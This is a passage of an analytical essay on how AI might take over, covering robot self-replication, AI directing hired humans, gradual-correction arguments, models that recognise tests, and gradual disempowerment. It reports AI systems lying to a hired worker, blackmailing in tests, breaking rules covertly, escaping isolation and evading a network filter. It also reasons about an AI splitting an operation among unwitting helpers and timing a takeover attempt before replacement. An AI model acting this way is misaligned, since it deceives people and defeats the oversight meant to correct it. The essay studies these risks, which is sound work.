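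In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 article, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers and makes them more productive. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves as fast as some living things do.

Suppose the world starts with 20,000 capable humanoids. Reaching 8 billion, about one for every person, would require a 400,000-fold increase, or about 18.6 doublings. The table compares this with a start from 5 million, today's number of industrial robots. These are illustrations, since today's industrial robots could not do the work.

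| Time for the number to double | From 20,000 to 8 billion | From 5 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years, as for industrial robots now | 149 years | 85 years |
| 1 year | 18.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 3 months | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

Starting with 250 times as many robots saves only eight doublings, so the speed of doubling matters much more than the starting number. Half of all the robots appear in the last doubling, so if the number doubled every three months, the world would have to make 4 billion robots in the last three months.

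Special materials would be a bigger obstacle to building billions of robots than ordinary metal. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, 8 billion of them would weigh 480 million tonnes, about as much as the steel the world makes in three months. But robots' electric motors commonly use strong magnets made with rare-earth metals. If each robot needed 2 kilograms of these magnets, 8 billion robots would need 16 million tonnes, about 60 times what the world now makes in a year. Designers could use other motors, but these tend to be heavier or weaker. The robots would also need a lot of power. If they drew an average of 200 watts each, they would use more than two fifths as much electricity as the world uses now.

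The time it takes to build factories also limits growth. Doubling every three months would require building new plants, and new mines to supply them, in less than a third of the ten months Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory. The first few doublings could go faster because companies can convert existing plants. Car makers produce around 90 million vehicles a year, which together weigh as much as 2 billion such robots. A car plant cannot simply switch to making robot hands and sensors, but the comparison shows that humanoid production could grow very quickly from its present low level, so fast early growth would not prove that robots can reproduce.

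The hardest condition to meet is that robots must do *all* the work. If people still had to do 5% of it, and their number and productivity stayed the same, output could grow at most twentyfold, which is a little over four of the 18.6 doublings. The remaining work would probably be the kind that Brooks thinks will be hardest for robots, such as repairing unfamiliar machines by touch. For the next several years, growth in the number of robots is therefore much more likely to depend on orders and investment than on robots building more robots. In the longer run, the argument is sound if robots can do the remaining work too, and nobody has shown that they can't. Butler's remark that machines could not reproduce without human help is still true, but that could change as engineering improves.

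### Getting people to do the physical work

An AI could act on the world through people, without needing robots. More than 3 billion people have jobs, over 600 for every industrial robot, and many of them take instructions by phone or computer from someone they have never met. Software can send a payment, place an order or impersonate a manager. In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its GPT-4 model persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots by claiming to have a vision impairment. This shows that a model could tell a useful lie, but the researchers gave it a good deal of help, so the test doesn't show that it could run an operation on its own.

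Sun and Zhang note that an agent can combine individually harmless robot commands to produce a harmful result. An agent can do the same with paid jobs. One person might rent a building, another install computers in it, and a third look after the cooling, each doing ordinary work.

Helpers can also refuse, as the volunteer did in the British institute's tests, or report what they see. If each helper has an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation, the chance of exposure is about 10% with 10 helpers and 63% with 100. Helpers who notice nothing odd would be safer for the AI, but some jobs are hard to disguise. Hiring an army under a false name, for example, is much harder than hiring an electrician.

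An AI would face less of this risk if a company or government had put it in charge of budgets and staff. People would follow its instructions as part of their jobs, and it would not need to hide that the instructions came from it. Human rulers also depend on other people to carry out their orders, and some have kept power for decades over populations that wanted them gone.

Human workers could still strike or sabotage the AI's machines. They would lose that leverage if robots could run the mines, factories and power stations.

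## Whether gradual development lets people correct mistakes

As long as machines need human workers, people keep some leverage over them and have time to correct mistakes. Many sceptics expect people to use that time well. They argue that each AI system will differ only a little from the last, so dangerous faults will appear while they are still small, and engineers will fix them long before any system could take over.

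### The comparison with aircraft

Yann LeCun expects AI to become very safe the way jet airliners did, through decades of careful engineering. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he mocks the idea of building the first transatlantic jet and sending it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard. One of his slides, reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

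LeCun argues that nobody can make human-level AI safe yet because nobody knows how to build it. Once a design takes shape, he says, engineers can give it objectives with built-in guardrails, so that it chooses only among actions that stay within set limits. He expects them to test early versions and fix the failures they find. LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, but he expects engineers to have spent years correcting the design by then.

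The date on the slide is too early by LeCun's own estimate. He has said that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so the equivalent date for jets would be around 1930, when their designers could sensibly have started to think about safety.

Developing jets also took more trial and error than he suggests, and Time added an editor's note about this. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, made changes based on guesses about the cause, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Engineers then repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it split, which pointed to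 metal fatigue.

Aviation did become safe, so the example mostly supports LeCun. But after each failure, everyone outside the aircraft was still free to investigate, and the Comet could not resist being grounded.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for gradual correction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop capable systems from getting too much of it.

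Organisations give a machine serious responsibilities only after it has done well with smaller ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Bostrom's paper-clip machine would fail early tests like this one, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

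Narayanan and Kapoor also list many ways to control a system besides giving it good goals or having a person approve every action. Operators can limit its access to what its task requires, stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, make its actions reversible, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, because better AI also helps to detect deception and developers can examine a model's internals.

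AI can strengthen defences in the same way. Google has used language models to improve automatic tools that search open-source software for security flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that such tools have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download them, yet they mostly helped defenders, who have fuller access to their own systems. They concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

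*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control can be enough without alignment. Whether it can be enough depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. If they are wrong, a system might find ways around restrictions that its operators believe are secure. OpenAI's agents, which were not superintelligent, did this in July 2026 when they escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face. That failure is evidence against the controls OpenAI used, but not against better ones.

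### Whether one project could leave the others behind

Defenders can keep pace only if no single AI project gets far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one would, on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Their exchanges are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving itself.

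Yudkowsky expected a small team to have a few deep insights into how intelligence works and to build an AI able to rewrite itself. Each improvement would help the AI make further ones, until it outclassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought this possible but unlikely, because useful innovations usually come in many small pieces from many people.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a head start in tools that improve tools could ever let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, it would have done so for this team. Instead, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Having the right ideas early was not enough, because working tools also need thousands of small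 insights from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also compared three great accelerations in history. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, perhaps half the gain went to the original farmers and half to neighbours who copied them. The pioneers of industry in northern Europe gained a large advantage but did not take over the whole world. He attributed the trend to information leaking more easily, which let others catch up.

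Yudkowsky answered that AI projects of the time shared little and mostly wrote their own code, so they resembled separate species more than firms in one economy. He also said that his argument would hold even if the explosion took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

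Hanson's view has held up better on this point so far. He predicted that powerful AI would get its abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources, and less from new designs. Yudkowsky had imagined the critical program running on a 2 GHz processor. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that compute turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied. In late 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. But Yudkowsky was right that the ability to learn mattered more than stored sentences, while Hanson had some hope for Cyc, a project that entered knowledge by hand.

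Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves, and a lead of a few months could grow if AI sped up the leader's research. Even if Hanson is right, people might still lose control to many competing AI systems instead of one. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that whether he or Hanson was right, people with ordinary biological brains could be left behind.

### Warnings from systems that cannot win

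The argument for gradual correction needs four things to be true:

- Dangerous faults appear in systems too weak to do lasting damage.
- Tests predict how a system will behave in use.
- People correct faults faster than growing capability makes them dangerous.
- Companies and governments act on the warnings.

Since 2025, faults in AI systems have come to light earlier than many people feared. In a published experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive a year before agents broke into a real company. Those agents also wrote down much of their reasoning in plain English. People would have seen none of this if every AI hid its faults until it could take over.

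Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such lessons may not carry over. In their view, as long as no AI is capable of defeating humanity, any takeover attempt fails and developers can learn from it. Once an AI is capable of it, an attempt succeeds and nobody is left to learn. Engineers therefore have to develop their methods on AIs that cannot defeat humanity, and those methods have to work the first time they are used on one that can. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

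Small steps do not remove this problem, because one of them still takes AI from being unable to win to being able to. But they may make the change less abrupt. An AI that has just become able to win might have only a modest chance of success, and might misjudge that chance. Whether people get a failed attempt to learn from would then depend heavily on how long the AI waits. In a hypothetical case, if it attempts a takeover as soon as it has a 5% chance, people get a failed attempt 95% of the time. If it waits until it has a 90% chance, they get one only 10% of the time.

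An AI might have reason to be impatient if it expects its developers to replace it with a model that has different goals, because waiting could mean losing its only chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were both impatient and mistaken about the scorer. This is encouraging, but corrections could change it. Suppose a company's tests detect 90 of a model's 100 faults and the company fixes all 90. The model then passes every test but still has the ten faults that the tests cannot find.

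Yudkowsky and Soares therefore identify a real limit on what people can learn from weak systems, but they do not show that the lessons fail to apply to stronger ones. A method that has worked on ten successive models, each more capable than the last, is more likely to work on the eleventh than a method nobody has tried. Some faults may also have the same cause at every level of ability.

### Models that recognise a test

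Researchers can test an AI that might be waiting for an opportunity by staging one. They make it appear to a model that nobody is watching or that it could copy itself elsewhere, and see whether it takes the chance. This works only if the model does not detect that the opportunity is fake.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so they would probably score higher.

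Recognising a test is a problem because it affects how a model behaves. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that its situation was real. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported that extra training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of cases in their tests. They also found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they thought someone was testing them. Part of the improvement might therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests.

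Developers have ways to respond to this. They can examine a model's internal workings, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more. Developers can also build tests from recordings of real work, as Biyani and colleagues did with stop requests. Or they can monitor systems in actual use, but monitoring finds a fault only once the system is in a position to act on it.

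The opposite mistake, believing that the real world is a test, is also dangerous. It may explain how one agent treated the volunteer in the British institute's runs.

Tests can mislead even if a model never detects that it is being tested. Sienicki and Sienicki (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026) distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and note that evidence about one reveals little about the other. A test may also leave out the tools, permissions and users the system will have in practice. They add that such gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden danger exists.

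### How fast people would have to correct

Even when AI improves gradually, it can change faster than people can respond. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, it will double six times, becoming 64 times as long, during the two years a law might take to pass and come into force. A time horizon of two hours when legislators began would be 128 hours when the law took effect, which is more than three weeks of full-time work. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during shorter and longer delays.

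| Time horizon doubles every | Two-week software fix | Six-month safety review | Two-year law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.08 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.05 times | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |

Even the fastest of these rates poses little risk to a company that can correct a fault in two weeks. Legislatures have a much harder time keeping up. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Act's duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

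The factor of 64 does not measure danger, since an AI that can work for three weeks is not 64 times as likely to take over as one that can work for two hours. A well-written law also does not have to be rewritten for each new model. If it requires an independent audit before any release, it applies even to models that nobody had imagined when it passed, so the delay in passing it matters only once.

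Sienicki and Sienicki describe the race between AI and its safeguards as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, C_control is people's combined ability to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems, and t is time. The gap between C_AI and C_control widens whenever C_AI grows faster, even if neither jumps suddenly. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula only helps to organise the question.

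Smooth growth can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, while control starts at 8 and doubles every two years. Suppose also that control is adequate as long as it at least matches capability.

| Year | Capability | Control | Control minus capability | Control divided by capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
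| 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 128 | −128 | 0.5 |

The safety margin in the fourth column grows for four years, so someone watching it would think that control was succeeding, but two years later the margin is gone. The ratio in the last column gives an earlier warning because it falls from the start, though control remains adequate for the first six years.

A widening gap does not by itself prove that control has failed. Safeguards may still have plenty of margin, or developers may delay a release until the safeguards are ready. A gap that stays the same, meanwhile, may have been unsafe all along. Averages can also hide problems, because excellent protection against one kind of failure does not make up for poor protection against another.

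### What companies did with the warnings of 2026

Close competition makes it hard for one AI project to leave the rest behind, but it also means that any project that pauses will lose ground. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. If a rival is three months behind, a two-month pause gives up two thirds of the lead, and a four-month pause puts the rival ahead.

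Companies paused anyway. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, six months after dropping its pledge, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it announced a much broader pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. (The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.)

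On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This is the best evidence for the view that gradual development lets people correct mistakes, because a company found a serious fault before the public could use the model and gave up a valuable product without a law requiring it to.

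The evidence that the corrections worked is weaker. The escape of 20 September came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. It may have had a different cause from the July attack, but, as with the Comet, the first round of changes had not made the system safe. The delay may also have been short, since by late November Kan and colleagues had included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a test of recent releases. A short delay would be consistent with either a quick, successful repair or a rush back to the market.

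Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward caution. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise shut down. But Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its licence, so the example depends on regulators having that power. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that social media companies could neglect safety because it was hard to trace any particular harm to their products. An AI's escape from a test is easier to trace if somebody notices it.

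### Governments and the pressure to stay ahead

Competition between countries adds to the pressure to move quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for a race to the bottom on accidents, because a country that neglects safety mostly hurts itself. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair for ordinary accidents, but a takeover would not stay in the country where it began. They also leave out military AI, where governments have the strongest motive to hurry.

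So far the United States has relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported in November that intelligence agencies also check leading models before release, again under a voluntary arrangement. Trump has meanwhile signed orders to limit regulation by the states and has stressed the importance of beating China. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help if both use it.

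Voluntary rules have some value because they can take effect in weeks instead of years, and because a company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff. They are least reliable when a company would lose its lead by keeping its promise, as Anthropic's change of policy in February showed.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put less effort into restricting models and more into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They want help for schools, hospitals and power grids to find and fix their own weaknesses, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This approach is sensible if dangerous abilities spread to freely available models within months despite restrictions, whether or not an AI ever tries to take over. But their case that society can adapt in time relies on institutions such as the American government, whose record on resilience they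 call underwhelming. They blame a policymaking process that has become slow and easy to block.

Slow AI progress would not necessarily make mistakes easier to correct. In the debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a "slow" takeoff meant that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Even that would be faster than any growth in history. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes such a future as one with many chances to influence events but nobody in charge. People would have time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but the outcome would depend on political and economic competition among many parties.

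In November, Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that people might lose control of self-improving AI and that the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to machines. Two months earlier, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new leading models and negotiating an agreement with China.

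Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing superintelligence, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology. Sanders has called on the new Democratic majority to act. To become law, the bill would need either a two-thirds vote in both houses or the signature of the president, who has vowed never to "stifle" AI.

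## Takeover without a runaway superintelligence

It would be easier to develop safeguards in time if AI improved slowly. However, people could still lose control to AI that never improves explosively or becomes much cleverer than they are. AI systems might overwhelm people by their numbers, or people might hand over so much work and so many decisions that they could no longer take them back.

### Many copies of one capable worker

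Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the argument from numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog. He imagined an AI that could do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so its owner could use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy:

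10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of work

The computing power that trained the first system could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

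The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures of 10²⁹ operations for training and about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain. With those figures, the same calculation gives only 1.8 million copies running for a year. That is still more than the number of people on active duty in the US military, and each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist or engineer.

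The copies might also work faster than people, though probably by less than some writers suggest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that microprocessors run at least a million times as fast as neurons, and imagines a mind that does 11 days' worth of thinking every second. But a model needs an enormous number of operations for each piece of text it writes, and the language models that steered robots in July 2026 produced less than one command a second.

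### Shared goals, secrecy and access

Karnofsky deliberately left out the question of motive. He asked the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and argued only that such systems could win. Even this limited conclusion needs several things to be true:

- The copies share a goal that conflicts with human control, and AI systems from rival companies join them.
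- They mostly behave well until they can win. Some get caught misbehaving, but not enough for people to stop using AI.
- They get hold of at least one site that people cannot or will not shut down. Human allies could rent one for them, a government could protect one, or the copies could fake their records on a company's own servers.

The attack on Hugging Face makes the first assumption easier to believe than it was in 2022, because hundreds of agents worked together without being asked to. But all of them were OpenAI's, and they were trying to pass a test, which is a much narrower goal than a shared plan for the world.

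The plan would be much harder to keep secret. If one copy in a million told a person about it, 317 million copies would produce about 317 reports. Copies of the same model tend to make similar decisions, so the true rate might be far lower, but at least one agent at OpenAI did refuse to join the others. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. Companies paused training in 2026 over much smaller incidents, which suggests he was too pessimistic about how people respond. A pause would be far more disruptive, though, if AI already ran hospitals, banks and armies.

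Restricting AI would not remove the danger either. If people ran very few human-level systems, most of the world's computers would be available to one that escaped. Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in the essay, calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The escaped system would have to break into computers or rent them through human helpers, without being noticed while it was still small and easy to stop.

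A common objection is that AI systems with different owners would check one another. Karnofsky answers that this does not help if the systems are willing to cooperate against people, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity. That is true, but it assumes the systems would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. A company's AI guards could be useful even with imperfect goals, as long as they had no interest in helping the AI systems trying to break in. A better reason to doubt that AI systems would check one another is that developers train them by similar methods on much the same text, so the guards might share the intruders' faults.

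### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to takeover that requires no conspiracy or rebellion. It argues that economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A factory can't run without workers, and an army can't fight without soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to run without people. AI that replaced human work would weaken both kinds, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

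In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working, and they largely decide what the economy produces by spending it. Competition would give companies good reasons to replace their staff with AI, which they can copy and run day and night without the taxes and rules that apply to employees. Firms and students might also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to acquire it, making replacement more likely. People might not see a warning in their wages. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified economic model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

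People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the spending people control starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 20 years people would have 1.8 times as much to spend, but their share of the economy would have fallen to 19%. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Much of the remedy it proposes concerns how society adopts AI and supports people, since no single faulty system causes the loss.

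The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that held it tended to disappear too. AI could write, recommend and repeat ideas without that check, and much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which easily take on the character. But Sydney did little damage, and it was mostly people who spread it.

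Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat the population. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on the profits of AI to today's "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil. These states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Oil income does not always undermine democracy, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens to serve as judges, soldiers and civil servants. A state that used AI for policing, surveillance and administration would need them much less, and could also stop protests before they grew.

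### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government would only move the problem if it tried to repair a damaged economy by, for instance, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People who had lost their bargaining power as workers would then rely on the state for their income, just when the state needed them less than ever. Companies that had grown rich on AI could lobby against the tax and try to win over the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state instead took control of what AI could publish, it would gain power over the opinions of the people who are supposed to control it.

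The paper recommends tracking the change through measures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. It also suggests taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own and compulsory human oversight. But it predicts that such limits will mostly be stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading rules that cost them more profit, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't.

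This argument explains the incentives well, but it is much less convincing as a forecast. It doesn't specify how fast human influence would decline or when the loss would become permanent. People often reverse decisions that follow from strong incentives, as they did when they eventually restricted tobacco.

### Whether workers, owners and voters would allow it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as passive. These accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union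 and China to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ, so a loss of control in one need not spread to the others.

Jedlička is right that any realistic account has to include resistance, but resistance can fail. He says himself that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they struck partly over AI and won rules on its use, but the studios still needed writers. A strike loses its force once the employer can manage without the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict, perhaps between people who live off the technology and people who have lost their jobs to it.

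Another objection is that people would keep control as owners even if nobody worked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which AI may replace nearly all human labour but people still take part in the economy as investors and consumers. Shareholders can replace a company's managers without being cleverer than them. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy owned so much at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs during it.

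The aristocrats lost out to other people, so the example does not show that owners would lose out to their own machines. A stronger reply is that a right protects owners only if it can be enforced. If an owner cannot follow what the company's AI is doing, and other AI systems advise the court that would hear a complaint, the owner may be unable to enforce the right to overrule the machine. Most people also own too little to live on without wages, and they would lose their influence long before the large shareholders did.

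Votes might protect them better. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is evidence that governments do not serve only the people whose labour they need. But the state that pays their pensions is run by people who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and it relies on people to carry out what voters decide. Voters and owners could use their legal powers to stop gradual disempowerment at many points, provided they acted before AI ran the institutions that enforce those powers.

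### Gorillas, dogs and competition among machines

Stuart Russell has compared the makers of superhuman AI to the ancestors of gorillas. The Taipei Times (2024) explains this "gorilla problem" by saying that about 10 million years ago, those ancestors gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans, who were physically weaker but more intelligent. Hendrycks adds that the survival of gorillas now depends entirely on people. The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will. It is a weaker guide to what AI would do, because the ancestors of gorillas did not design, train or test humans before releasing them.

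Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, doubts that design will decide the matter. Natural selection can happen without genes, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI meets all three conditions, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He expects competition to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it may earn its owner more. A system that is awkward to switch off is more likely to stay in use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish if it helps build more intelligent successors that people understand less well.

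Agents that bend the rules could become common with only a small advantage, if it lasts. Suppose 1% of agents bend the rules and spread 5% more than honest ones in each round of copying. They would make up half of all agents after about 94 rounds, which is nearly eight years if a round takes a month and less than two if it takes a week. But if fines and lost customers made them spread 5% less than honest agents, they would almost vanish in the same time. These figures are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on what the market and the law reward. Hendrycks himself proposes regulation and other institutions to counter the pressure.

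Dogs are a better comparison than gorillas in one respect, because people chose which dogs to breed. AI companies also choose which systems to copy, and customers avoid products that harm them. This kind of selection can produce a friendly, obedient animal, and it works well for dogs because a breeder can see which ones bite. But a buyer may be unable to tell a useful AI from one that only appears useful, and both would then sell equally well. Some buyers also want something other than friendliness, as people did when they bred dogs for guarding and fighting, and as armies do when they buy weapons.

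Evolutionary theory also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would act together as a species. Selection does not work for the good of a species, as Hendrycks stresses, and selfish individuals tend to take advantage of generous ones. If competition made AI systems selfish, they would have reason to betray one another, which would make Karnofsky's united population less likely. But a divided group can still dominate others, as humans did when they took over most of the gorillas' habitat during centuries of fighting one another.

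### Trade and coexistence

Many animals with conflicting interests live side by side. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily kill their young. The wolves usually leave the monkeys alone and hunt rodents in the same grassland. People could wipe out honeybees but keep them because they pollinate crops.

The economic principle of comparative advantage explains why even very unequal partners might trade. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write 1 program or do 5 repairs. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one repair, it could write 10 programs. It therefore gains if it gives a person fewer than 10 programs for a repair, and the person gains if they get more than the fifth of a program they could have written in the time the repair took.

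The principle shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. If running another copy of the AI cost less than a person's food and rent, the price of a repair could fall below what a person would have to charge to cover them. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the number of US horses and mules fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. The principle also assumes that neither side can simply take what it wants. Rainforest animals mostly have nothing that people would trade for, and human indifference does not protect them when somebody wants to clear the land.

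AI's need for people to build and repair its machines would protect people only until robots could do that work. Coexistence is also a better answer to the fear of extinction than to the fear of a takeover, because people could survive alongside AI and still lose control of their lives. A pet dog may live longer and eat better than a wolf, but its owners decide where it lives and whether it has puppies.

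### Which limits still apply

Evidence that AI progress will level off near human ability does not rule out either route. Other limits of time and energy still apply, though they affect the two routes differently.

| Limit | Many copies | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving at about human level | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |
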